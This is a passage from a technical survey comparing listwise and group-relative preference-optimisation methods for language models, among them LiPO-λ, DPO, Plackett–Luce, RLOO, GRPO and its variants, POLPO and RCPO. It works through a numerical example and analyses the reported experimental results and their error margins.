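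The reward model's confidence also affects some of these updates. Suppose an overconfident reward model had labelled the four responses 0.99, 0.84, 0.69 and 0.01. The order would be unchanged, so the DPO and Plackett–Luce updates would be too. The LiPO-λ pushes would become +0.17, +0.09, −0.04 and −0.22, and A would gain on B only a little over half as fast as before. InfoNCA is more sensitive to overconfidence, because the labels determine the target scores as well as how fast the scores move. A developer can compensate by adjusting α if the overconfidence is uniform, but not if the reward model is overconfident on some prompts and cautious on others.

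Human rankings contain no such numbers to distort, but they also don't show how much better one response is than another. For a dataset in which people had ranked three responses, Liu and colleagues set the chance of one response beating another to 0 or 1 and counted a response's comparison with itself as ½. Every list then gets the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. LiPO-λ can still give more weight to the top of such a list, but the gaps between labels are the same for every prompt, so they don't reflect actual differences in quality.

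Still, LiPO-λ limits the damage from a common labelling error. A labeller is most likely to reverse two responses when they are close in quality, and LiPO-λ gives those pairs small weights. If the labels of B and C were swapped, the mistaken comparison would have a weight of only 0.08, whereas DPO over all pairs would weight it the same as any other.

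## Group-relative scores in online reinforcement learning

The losses described so far can all train on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses throughout training. It writes several for each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. Researchers call the responses to one prompt a *group*, so the group size is the list size K. An automatic check, such as a test suite for code or the known answer to a mathematics problem, usually gives a reward of 1 to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one.

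### The rest of the group as a baseline

REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, weights ∇log π(y|x) for each sampled response by its reward. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy. With the example's labels as rewards, REINFORCE would push up all four responses, including D, because even D's reward of 0.1 is positive. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without biasing the update, provided the baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response.

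Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, learns its baseline with a second network, which takes up memory. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, uses the other responses in the group instead:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the other K−1 responses

The result is called the *advantage*, and the direction of the update is

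(1/K) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

The advantage thus plays the same role as the push in the earlier losses. For A it is 0.9 − 0.467, or +0.43, which is also the average of A's leads over B, C and D (0.2, 0.3 and 0.8). RLOO therefore amounts to comparing all pairs and weighting each by its gap in reward, so A over D counts eight times as much as B over C.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

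Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The four labels have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.295. The last two columns below repeat the pushes from two losses that use only the order.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Push, all pairs | Push, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.43 | +1.10 | +1.27 | +0.72 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
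| C | 0.6 | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.61 | −0.83 | −0.62 |

GRPO pushes B and C up because both are above average, while the order-only losses push them down. C is above average only because D is so poor, and the order-only losses don't take into account how poor D is. They push B down because its current score is already too high. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, they push B up, as GRPO does.

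GRPO calculates advantages without using the scores. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, though many developers omit it when the rewards come from automatic checks. Subtracting each response's score from its reward before centring would make the advantages equal to the pushes from Direct Reward Optimisation with a perfectly fitted baseline.

Generating responses is slow, so GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same group. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, π_old, and the update has to allow for this:

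1. For each token, compute the ratio ρ = π/π_old.
2. Take the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A, where clipping holds the ratio within the stated range.
3. Average over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and take a step that raises the result.

When ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in a good response once that probability reaches 1.2 times its value under π_old. On the first step, every ratio is 1, and the update has the same form as RLOO's, with each response's log-probability averaged over its tokens.

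GRPO uses list-level feedback with a pointwise loss. Each term of the loss contains the probability of one response, and the other responses affect it only through the advantage, which training treats as a constant.

### What the division removes

With two responses, the mean is the midpoint of the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. A against D, with a gap of 0.8, gives the same advantages as B against C, with a gap of 0.1. RLOO would give ±0.8 for the first pair and ±0.1 for the second.

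For longer lists, normalisation preserves the relative spacing of the rewards but removes their overall spread. The rewards 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 and the rewards 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 both give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. This helps if the reward model happens to use a narrower range on some prompts than on others, but it hurts if the responses are about equally good, because noise in the reward model then drives a full-sized update.

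*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, one GRPO step on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, this difference is multiplied by the variance instead. The two multipliers compare as follows in a group of eight.

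| Correct responses | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under GRPO, a prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts counts 66% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 44% without the division by the standard deviation. The division shifts weight towards very hard and very easy prompts, which is the bias its critics object to. As a result, GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate, p. With large groups it follows the gradient of arcsin √p instead, so a rise in p from 5% to 6% counts more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

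Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by (K−1)/K. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry problems: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and one that divides by the mean. None was consistently best.

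### Groups without a signal

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. (GRPO's formula would be 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation.) For a policy that solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^K + (1−p)^K

If each response independently passes with probability p, the chance that all eight responses in a group pass or all fail is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 85% when p is 0.98. The group-relative scores are then all zero and give no training signal, so more groups are wasted as training pushes p towards 1.

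DAPO, another 2025 variant, deals with this by *dynamic sampling*, which discards the unanimous groups and samples further prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of signal in each update steady but requires more generation. It also provides no signal from a problem that the policy never solves.

### GRPO, DPO and groups of two

GRPO's contrast between correct and wrong responses resembles DPO, and Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is a form of DPO. DPO contrasts two responses from a fixed dataset, while GRPO contrasts all the correct responses the policy has just produced with all the wrong ones. In their account, the group is useful mainly because it supplies these contrasts, and an accurate estimate of the average reward matters less. The gradients of two responses to the same prompt have much in common, so subtracting one from the other cancels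 noise.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average over every correct–wrong pair in the group. The DPO gradient has the same form with different weights, so the paper calls the two methods equivalent up to weighting. However, the weighting affects where training ends. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the correct answer's margin over the wrong one grows. Because GRPO's weight doesn't depend on this margin, GRPO keeps pushing to widen it until clipping stops the updates or the policy no longer produces wrong answers.

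If the group only supplies contrasts, two responses should be enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues tested this by training three models, two with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on mathematics problems with groups of 2 and 16 responses. They also trained two of the models on a second dataset, and evaluated each of the five resulting settings on five benchmarks. Training with groups of 2 used 0.15 million responses instead of 1.2 million and took 74% to 84% less time.

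Wu, Ma and colleagues report that training with groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance achieved with groups of 16, but that figure includes accuracy the models had before training. Average accuracy across all settings and benchmarks was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of 16, so the smaller groups kept about 94% of the improvement. The losses from using smaller groups were uneven. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, two of the five settings lost more than four points. One 1.5B model's chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 32 attempts fell from 56% to 47%.

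The comparison also changes the objective, not just the group size. With right-or-wrong rewards, two responses have a standard deviation of 0 or ½, so dividing by it only rescales the update. If the success rate is p, a correct response gets an average advantage of 1−p and a wrong one −p, the same values as before any division. A group of two therefore optimises the plain success rate, like Dr. GRPO, while a group of 16 comes close to optimising the arcsine objective.

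The responses in a small group are also more likely to all receive the same score. When p is 0.9, this happens in 82% of pairs and 19% of groups of 16. Wu, Ma and colleagues reply that eight pairs spread over training contain as many attempts at a hard problem as one group of 16, and that the later attempts come from a better policy. This holds when the total number of responses is equal, but in the main experiment the runs with pairs had an eighth as many. In a longer run on one dataset, they added DAPO-style resampling, and pairs then overtook groups of 16 in less time.

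All of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards, and Wu, Ma and colleagues leave graded rewards to future work. With graded rewards, the better response in a pair would still get an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. Averaged over many pairings, a response's advantage would be its chance of beating another sample from the policy minus its chance of losing to one. Training would therefore favour responses that beat the policy's other samples more often, regardless of the margin.

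### Other evidence on group size

DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tried groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the training objective fluctuated less as the group grew. A stronger KL penalty can also reduce these fluctuations, but too strong a penalty stops the policy from exploring.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives a formula for how large a group must be to nearly match the update from a very large one. Coming within a fraction δ of that update takes roughly 1/(8δ · p(1−p)) responses. For a shortfall of 5%, that means 10 responses when p is 0.5 and 28 when p is 0.1. But the formula describes how closely a small group reproduces GRPO's own weighting of prompts, and the results with pairs suggest that a policy can learn well without reproducing it closely.

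### From a reinforcement learning objective to Plackett–Luce

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both families of methods from one objective. They treat a batch of N responses as the unit and ask how probable it is that a batch from the policy would produce the observed preferences. The logarithm of that probability has a lower bound:

average of log Φ(batch) − N · KL(q ‖ π)

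Here q is the improved policy, π is the current policy and Φ is the probability of the observed preferences given the responses. This is the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the log-probability of a ranking replaces the reward.

The choice of Φ determines the method. If Φ is the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking, with the policy's log-ratios as scores, maximising the bound fits the policy to the ranking, which for two responses gives DPO. If the feedback is instead a single preferred response, with probabilities proportional to e^r, the weight on response i is rᵢ − log Σ e^(rⱼ). Replacing the log of the sum with the group's average reward turns this into rᵢ − mean, which is GRPO's advantage before the division. This replacement is the weak step because it produces an upper bound on the weight, and as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge,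 maximising an upper bound need not maximise the quantity it bounds.

Qu and colleagues start from the usual objective but restrict it to the sampled group. They look for the distribution w over the K responses that maximises

Σ wᵢ · rᵢ − τ · KL(w ‖ P)

where P is the softmax of the scores, with each score measured against the policy that wrote the responses. At the first step P is uniform, and the solution is a softmax of r/τ. This is InfoNCA's target, now recomputed from fresh responses at every step. Setting τ to the standard deviation, as GRPO implicitly does, gives the four responses targets of 0.52, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.03. Subtracting the uniform 0.25 leaves pushes of +0.27, +0.01, −0.06 and −0.22. GRPO's advantages divided by four are +0.28, +0.11, +0.02 and −0.40, so the softmax version is much gentler on D and slightly lowers C.

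Qu and colleagues tested two versions of their method, Listwise Policy Optimization. The versions measure the distance to the target in opposite directions, and each was more accurate than the policy-gradient method with the same τ in 13 of 15 comparisons. The lead was largest in small groups. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept the target but replaced the softmax over the group with a separate term for each response. In that pointwise version every push is positive, so nothing lowers D directly.

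### Rankings in place of rewards

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their ordering of two responses is probably more reliable than the distance between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1)/(K − 1)

For the example, this gives +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. These values are proportional to the pushes from the all-pairs logistic loss at the start of training, when every score is zero. C goes down again because the method discards the information that D is far worse.

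The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, groups of eight responses and a separate reward model, with GPT-5 as the judge. On a summarisation task, the rank-based 8B model's win rate against the GRPO model at the same training step was between 52% and 61%. On open-ended chat, it was between 46% and 59%. The rank-based runs matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

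Part of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that with groups of eight, the squared size of the gradient's random part is about 1.7 times that under GRPO, and they report that the policy moves further from the reference model in the same number of steps. A run with GRPO's advantages scaled up to the same size would show how much the ranks themselves contribute.

Using ranks also makes errors on near-ties more harmful. *GRRM* (2026), which concerns machine translation, notes that any error in a reward model's ranking gives GRPO a misleading training signal. In the example, swapping B and C would do little damage when advantages are computed from scores, because +0.42 and +0.08 would trade places and both would stay positive. With ranks, B's advantage would drop from +0.67 to −0.67.

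The other danger is random noise in the rewards. De Vries and colleagues built a simple choice problem in which the best option's reward averages 10 and a distractor's averages zero but varies widely. GRPO settled on the best option, provided they lowered the learning rate as the noise grew. DPO drifted towards choosing at random, because a very noisy option wins about half of its comparisons. When they drew the rewards from a distribution with occasional enormous values, GRPO became unstable but the order-based methods did not. Ranks are therefore safer when the size of a reward is unreliable, and rewards are safer when their average matters.

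Follow the Winners keeps recent attempts in memory, draws small sets from them and trains the policy to imitate the best of each set. On the puzzle game Sokoban, it learned about as fast as GRPO and PPO when it imitated the best one or two attempts in each set of five. Training collapsed when it imitated the best three, because the policy then learned from failures whenever a set had fewer than three successes.

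A ranking can also be left incomplete. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train on responses that must pass several checks, and rank one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose the four responses are programs and there are three tests. A passes the first two, B only the third, C only the first, and D none. A ranks above C, and A, B and C all rank above D, but B is not comparable with A or C. Three complete rankings fit these results: A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and A, C, B, D.

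The POLPO method maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all the rankings that fit. With the example's current scores, that total is 0.30, and the pushes are +0.48, +0.07, +0.05 and −0.61. The rankings need not place B below A, so B's high score does no harm. The scores are the usual s, but the policy writes eight new responses per prompt.

After training with POLPO, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed every test on 44.7% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. GRPO reached 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed, and 41.5% when only passing all three earned a reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model, POLPO beat the better GRPO version by 1.3 points. Yamashita and colleagues also converted POLPO's initial pushes into fixed GRPO advantages, and the smaller model then reached only 40.5%. The partial ranking was therefore not enough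 by itself to produce the gain, some of which seems to come from pushes that adjust as the scores change.

Using the joint probability of the ranking helped more on MBPP than on following instructions. On MBPP with the smaller model, DPO applied to the same comparisons reached 39.7%, well below POLPO. On prompts with one to five formatting and content constraints, DPO satisfied all of them 61.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for POLPO and 57.1% for the better GRPO version. POLPO also gets no signal from a group in which each response passes a test that the others fail. No response then ranks above another, so the loss is zero even though none of them is correct.

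## Output quality and ranking accuracy in side-by-side experiments

Three studies trained several of these losses on the same lists of responses, so differences in the results should come mainly from the losses. Liu and colleagues compared seven losses in the LiPO experiments, released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025. Zhao, Wang and Yin tested PPA, their smoothed version of NDCG, against pairwise and listwise alternatives. Tang and Feng tested RCPO, their method for single-best and top-k feedback.

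| | LiPO | PPA | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | T5 (0.8B, 11B) | Qwen2 0.5B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| Responses per prompt | 8 samples from the starting model | 8, from several models | 5 samples from the starting model |
| Source of labels | 11B reward model | ArmoRM, a reward model | Skywork, a reward model |
| Main judges | The same reward model; PaLM 2 | ArmoRM; a second reward model; GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1-mini |
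| Opponent | The dataset's own response | The starting model | Older GPT-4 models; the dataset's preferred response |

All three studies report win rates, but against different opponents, so the percentages aren't comparable. In the first two, the reward model that labelled the training data also served as a judge. A policy can do well with such a judge by learning its quirks, so the other judges are more informative. Liu and colleagues also used their reward model to choose which checkpoint of each run to evaluate.

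### Pointwise losses against comparisons

Only the LiPO experiments trained plain pointwise losses on whole lists. The table gives the 0.8B model's win rates (%) on Reddit post summarisation (TL;DR) and helpful dialogue (Anthropic-HH).

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (pointwise) | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Cross-entropy (pointwise) | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
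| Softmax (listwise) | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The 95% intervals range from about ±0.6 to ±1.3 points. That is roughly the sampling error expected from several thousand validation prompts, so the intervals probably don't include variation between training runs.

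The pointwise losses trail DPO by 18 to 39 points. Each label is relative to the other responses in its list, so the labels average about 0.5 in every list. Hard prompts and harsh raters therefore can't explain the gap.

For squared error, the more likely cause is scale. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for every loss. At that setting, squared error trains the model to make a middling response, labelled 0.5, e^10 (about 22,000) times as probable as it was under the reference model, so training raises the probability of ordinary responses along with good ones. Cross-entropy avoids this because a label of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, and it did much better. It still fell short, which fits the suggestion by Gorbatovski and colleagues that pointwise losses use up capacity on the overall level of the scores. Tuning β separately for each loss might still have narrowed the gap.

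### Equal pairs, Plackett–Luce and weighted pairs

Once a loss compares responses, its exact form matters much less. DPO over all pairs and Plackett–Luce are almost tied in the LiPO results. Their largest difference is 1.5 points, on dialogue with PaLM 2 as judge, and even then the intervals overlap slightly. The two losses weight the bottom of a list quite differently, but this seems to have had little effect on what the models wrote.

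LiPO-λ beat DPO in all four columns, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The lead is clearest on dialogue. On summaries, the intervals overlap when PaLM 2 is the judge. With the 11B policy, the lead shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, partly because DPO already won over 96% of the comparisons judged by the reward model and had little room left to improve.

Zhao, Wang and Yin included the LiPO-λ loss in their comparison, calling it LambdaRank. They built each list from four UltraFeedback responses and five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, keeping the two best, the two worst and four of the remaining five. The next table gives win rates (%) against each starting model. The "reward model" columns use the judge that did not label the data, and the Mistral figures come from the first version of the paper.

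| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B, reward model | Qwen2 0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, reward model | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-versus-worst | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 | – | – |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.3 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | – | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 73.0 | 59.6 |
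| Hinge, all pairs | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| Plackett–Luce (ListMLE) | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| LambdaRank | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 60.4 |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |

PPA comes first in five of the six columns, but never leads the runner-up by more than 1.4 points. The tables have no error bars. With 1,968 test prompts for the reward model and 805 for AlpacaEval, sampling error alone is around two to three points on each figure. Comparing models on the same prompts somewhat reduces the error in the difference, but probably not enough to distinguish most of these losses. Plackett–Luce and DPO over all pairs are again close, never more than 1.6 points apart.

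LambdaRank does not consistently beat DPO over all pairs in this study, because the result depends on the judge. DPO over all pairs did better according to both reward models for all three policies, while LambdaRank did better every time according to GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, but the split is the same for each policy. One possible but untested reason is that treating every pair equally fits the policy more closely to the order of the whole list. Other reward models may share that order, while GPT-4 Turbo sees only the finished answers.

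Zhao, Wang and Yin also tried several values of β for each loss, whereas LiPO kept β fixed. The best value varied between losses. On Qwen2, for example, the hinge loss worked best at 0.05 and the others at 0.1. A fixed β can therefore favour one loss over another by a few points, and most of the differences among the better losses are no larger than that.

### Human raters

Liu and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare responses from models trained with DPO, Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ. Three raters saw each set of responses, rated every response from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

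| Loss | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, average rating | HH, chosen as best | HH, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 19% | 3.63 | 20% | 3.66 |
| Plackett–Luce | 16% | 3.67 | 20% | 3.66 |
| LiPO-λ | 40% | 3.80 | 27% | 3.72 |

The remaining cases had no clear winner. On summaries, people chose LiPO-λ about twice as often as DPO, but the two models' win rates as judged by PaLM 2 differed by only 1.2 points. People compared the models' summaries directly, whereas PaLM 2 compared each one with the dataset's own summary. A model that already beats the dataset's summary can improve further without winning any more comparisons, so PaLM 2's win rates can miss differences that show up in a direct comparison.

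The Mistral results for PPA show the same pattern. By ArmoRM's scores, PPA won slightly fewer comparisons with the starting model than DPO over all pairs did (83.1% versus 83.3%), but beat the DPO model head to head. Zhao, Wang and Yin attribute this to PPA moving the whole distribution of scores further up than DPO did.

In the PPA paper's human evaluation, 20 raters judged 300 pairs of outputs across three match-ups. PPA won 68% of comparisons against the starting model, 55% against DPO and 54% against LiPO-λ. If each match-up had 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so only the win over the starting model is clear.

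People judged the outputs in these evaluations, but the training labels came from reward models. The only test that trained on human rankings was also in the LiPO experiments, and it used OpenAssistant conversations with three ranked responses each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rates were 27.1% for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so these rates correspond to about 42, 39.5 and 36.5 wins. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts, which is no evidence that it learns better from human rankings.

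### Naming the best one or two of five

To test RCPO, Tang and Feng used the model they were about to train to generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They ranked the responses with the Skywork reward model and cut the rankings to the length they needed. For the ordinary pairwise methods, they used the best and worst of the five.

The table below gives win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled AlpacaEval figure estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. SimPO is a pairwise method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

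| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 | 20.9 |
| KTO | 32.6 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 53.3 | 21.1 |
| SimPO, best-versus-worst | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| DPO, best-versus-worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top 2 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 | – |
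| Mallows-RMJ, best-versus-worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 | 27.4 |
| Plackett–Luce, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 | 25.1 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 | 25.4 |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 | 25.8 |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the raw AlpacaEval figures and 1 point for UltraFeedback, and the Arena-Hard intervals are about ±2 points.

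Mallows-RMJ with top-2 feedback has the highest win rate in three of the columns. It beats DPO by 12.8 points on raw AlpacaEval. Replacing DPO's loss with Mallows-RMJ's on the same best-versus-worst pairs accounts for 8.5 of those points, and moving from a pair to a top-2 list adds the other 4.3. On Arena-Hard, it beats DPO by 4.6 points, but the list accounts for only 0.7 of them, a difference well within the error. Much of RCPO's apparent success is therefore due to a better pairwise loss rather than to lists.

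Plackett–Luce gives a cleaner test of the effect of list feedback because it is the same as DPO when there are only two responses. Replacing the best-versus-worst pair with a choice from five responses raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 40.2% to 48.1%, but the length-controlled rate hardly changed. The models trained on lists evidently produced longer answers, and the judge scored these higher. The Mallows-RMJ pairwise model has a similar gap between its raw and length-controlled win rates, so lists aren't the only cause of the extra length.

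These results include no such correction for Arena-Hard or UltraFeedback. When Tang and Feng replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5-mini on Arena-Hard, no method trained on lists kept its advantage over DPO. The top-2 Mallows-RMJ model had a win rate of 25.8%, against 25.9% for DPO. The Mallows-RMJ model trained on pairs did best, at 27.4%.

The results for other starting models are also mixed. On Gemma 2 9B, the top-2 Mallows-RMJ model beat DPO by 3.7 points on raw AlpacaEval but lost to it by 2.4 points after length control. On Mistral 7B, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 17.7 points before length control and 6.3 after, an improvement too large to attribute to length alone. However, its Arena-Hard result was practically the same as DPO's (16.9% and 16.8%).

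### Longer lists and longer rankings

In the LiPO experiments on Reddit summaries, DPO, Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ all did better when trained on more than two responses per prompt than on two. Only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the number of responses grew. DPO and Plackett–Luce are identical for two responses, so the benefit they share comes from the extra responses.

Zhao, Wang and Yin also found that Qwen2 models trained on lists of more than two responses did clearly better than models trained on two, and many losses did best with eight. PPA did better than the other losses only when the lists had more than four responses.

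However, longer lists also provide more data. Both studies kept the prompts the same and added responses, so runs with eight responses per prompt had four times as many responses as runs with two, and 28 comparisons per prompt instead of one. These curves show that more responses to the same prompts help, but not that longer lists are better than spreading the same number of responses over more prompts.

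Tang and Feng varied the list size and the number of responses the annotator names, using the Mallows-RMJ loss on Llama 3.

| Responses in the list | Responses named, in order | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 2 (full ranking) | 39.6 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
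| 5 | 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 4 (full ranking) | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

Naming the top two of five responses was best on both AlpacaEval measures. Naming the top three was slightly better on Arena-Hard, but the differences there are all within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, ranking the last few responses seems to have made no difference or done slight harm.

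The benefit of naming a second response also depends on the loss. With Plackett–Luce, the top-2 model did slightly worse than the best-of-five model on every measure in the main table except Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini. It is therefore hard to recommend one ranking length for list-level feedback in general, but top-2 feedback is a sensible default for Mallows-RMJ with lists of five.

### Why all pairs helped in two studies and hurt in the third

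For Mistral 7B, switching DPO from the best-versus-worst pair to all pairs raised the reward-model win rate from 71.9% to 85.3%. LiPO's DPO models also improved with lists of more than two responses. In the RCPO experiments, however, training DPO on more pairs from each list lowered its length-controlled win rate from 41.2% to 33.0%. The three studies built their pairs differently.

| | LiPO | PPA | RCPO |
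|---|---|---|---|
| The single pair | Two samples from the model | Best and worst of eight | Best and worst of five |
| The larger set of pairs | All 28 from eight responses | All 28 from eight responses | The 7 that a top-2 list of five implies |
| How training used them | Together, in one loss | Together, averaged in one loss | As separate training examples |
| Effect on DPO | Better | Much better on Mistral, mixed on Qwen2 | Worse |

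The LiPO result is weak evidence about best-versus-worst pairs, because its single-pair condition started with only two responses per prompt. The conflict is between PPA and RCPO.

One difference between the PPA and RCPO data is the quality of the worst response. In the PPA data, four of the original nine responses came from the models behind UltraFeedback, some of which are weak. The worst of eight may be so poor that a 7B policy quickly learns to avoid it and then has little left to learn from the pair. Zhao, Wang and Yin call such responses trivial negatives. Their results support this explanation, because comparing the best response with each of the other seven worked about as well as using all 28 pairs. The policy mainly needed better responses to compare with the best one. In the RCPO data, all five responses came from the starting model, so even the worst was probably a plausible answer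 and the single best-worst pair was a stronger baseline.

That could explain why extra pairs brought no benefit in RCPO, but not why they did harm. Noisy labels on close pairs don't seem to explain the harm either. A top-2 list adds the comparison between first and second place, which a reward model can easily get wrong. But DPO on the seven pairs and the Plackett–Luce model trained on top-2 lists used exactly the same information, so bad labels should have hurt both. The Plackett–Luce model had a length-controlled win rate of 40.1%, and on UltraFeedback it won 64.0%, against 52.0% for DPO.

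The form of the loss is also an unlikely cause, since Plackett–Luce and DPO over all pairs performed almost equally in the other two studies. The remaining explanation is how the pairs were used in training. Tang and Feng say that splitting the data into pairs greatly inflated the dataset, and training took nearly eight times as long, which is consistent with treating each of the seven pairs as a separate example. If so, one pass over the data trains the policy on each of the top two responses four times and, with the batch size unchanged, takes seven times as many steps away from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfit under the same conditions, and that grouping the comparisons by prompt stopped the overfitting.

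Overfitting from repeated separate updates is therefore the most likely explanation. Poor tuning may have contributed, because a dataset seven times as large probably needs a lower learning rate or a higher β. A run that grouped and averaged the seven pairs would show whether the separate updates were the cause, but none of the three studies includes one.

The size of the drop also depends on the measure. On raw AlpacaEval, DPO fell only from 40.2% to 38.5%, which is within the error. Most of the length-controlled loss there therefore comes from longer answers. The Arena-Hard intervals also overlap. The fall of more than ten points on UltraFeedback is much too large to be noise.

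The RCPO result is a reason for developers to keep a prompt's pairs together instead of splitting lists into separate examples, but it gives little reason to avoid using all pairs when one update averages them.

### Measuring whether a model ranks correctly

Win rates measure the quality of a model's output but not whether training teaches the model to rank the responses in its data correctly, which appears to be the purpose of the losses.

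*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the better response has the higher score s, and *ranking accuracy* is the share in which the model gives it the higher probability. The two can differ because s measures only the change from the reference model.

In the four-response example, C and D have scores of 0 and −0.5, and β is 0.1, so training has multiplied the odds of C over D by e^5, or about 148. If D was 1,000 times as probable as C under the reference model, perhaps because D is shorter, it is still about seven times as probable after training. The pair then counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

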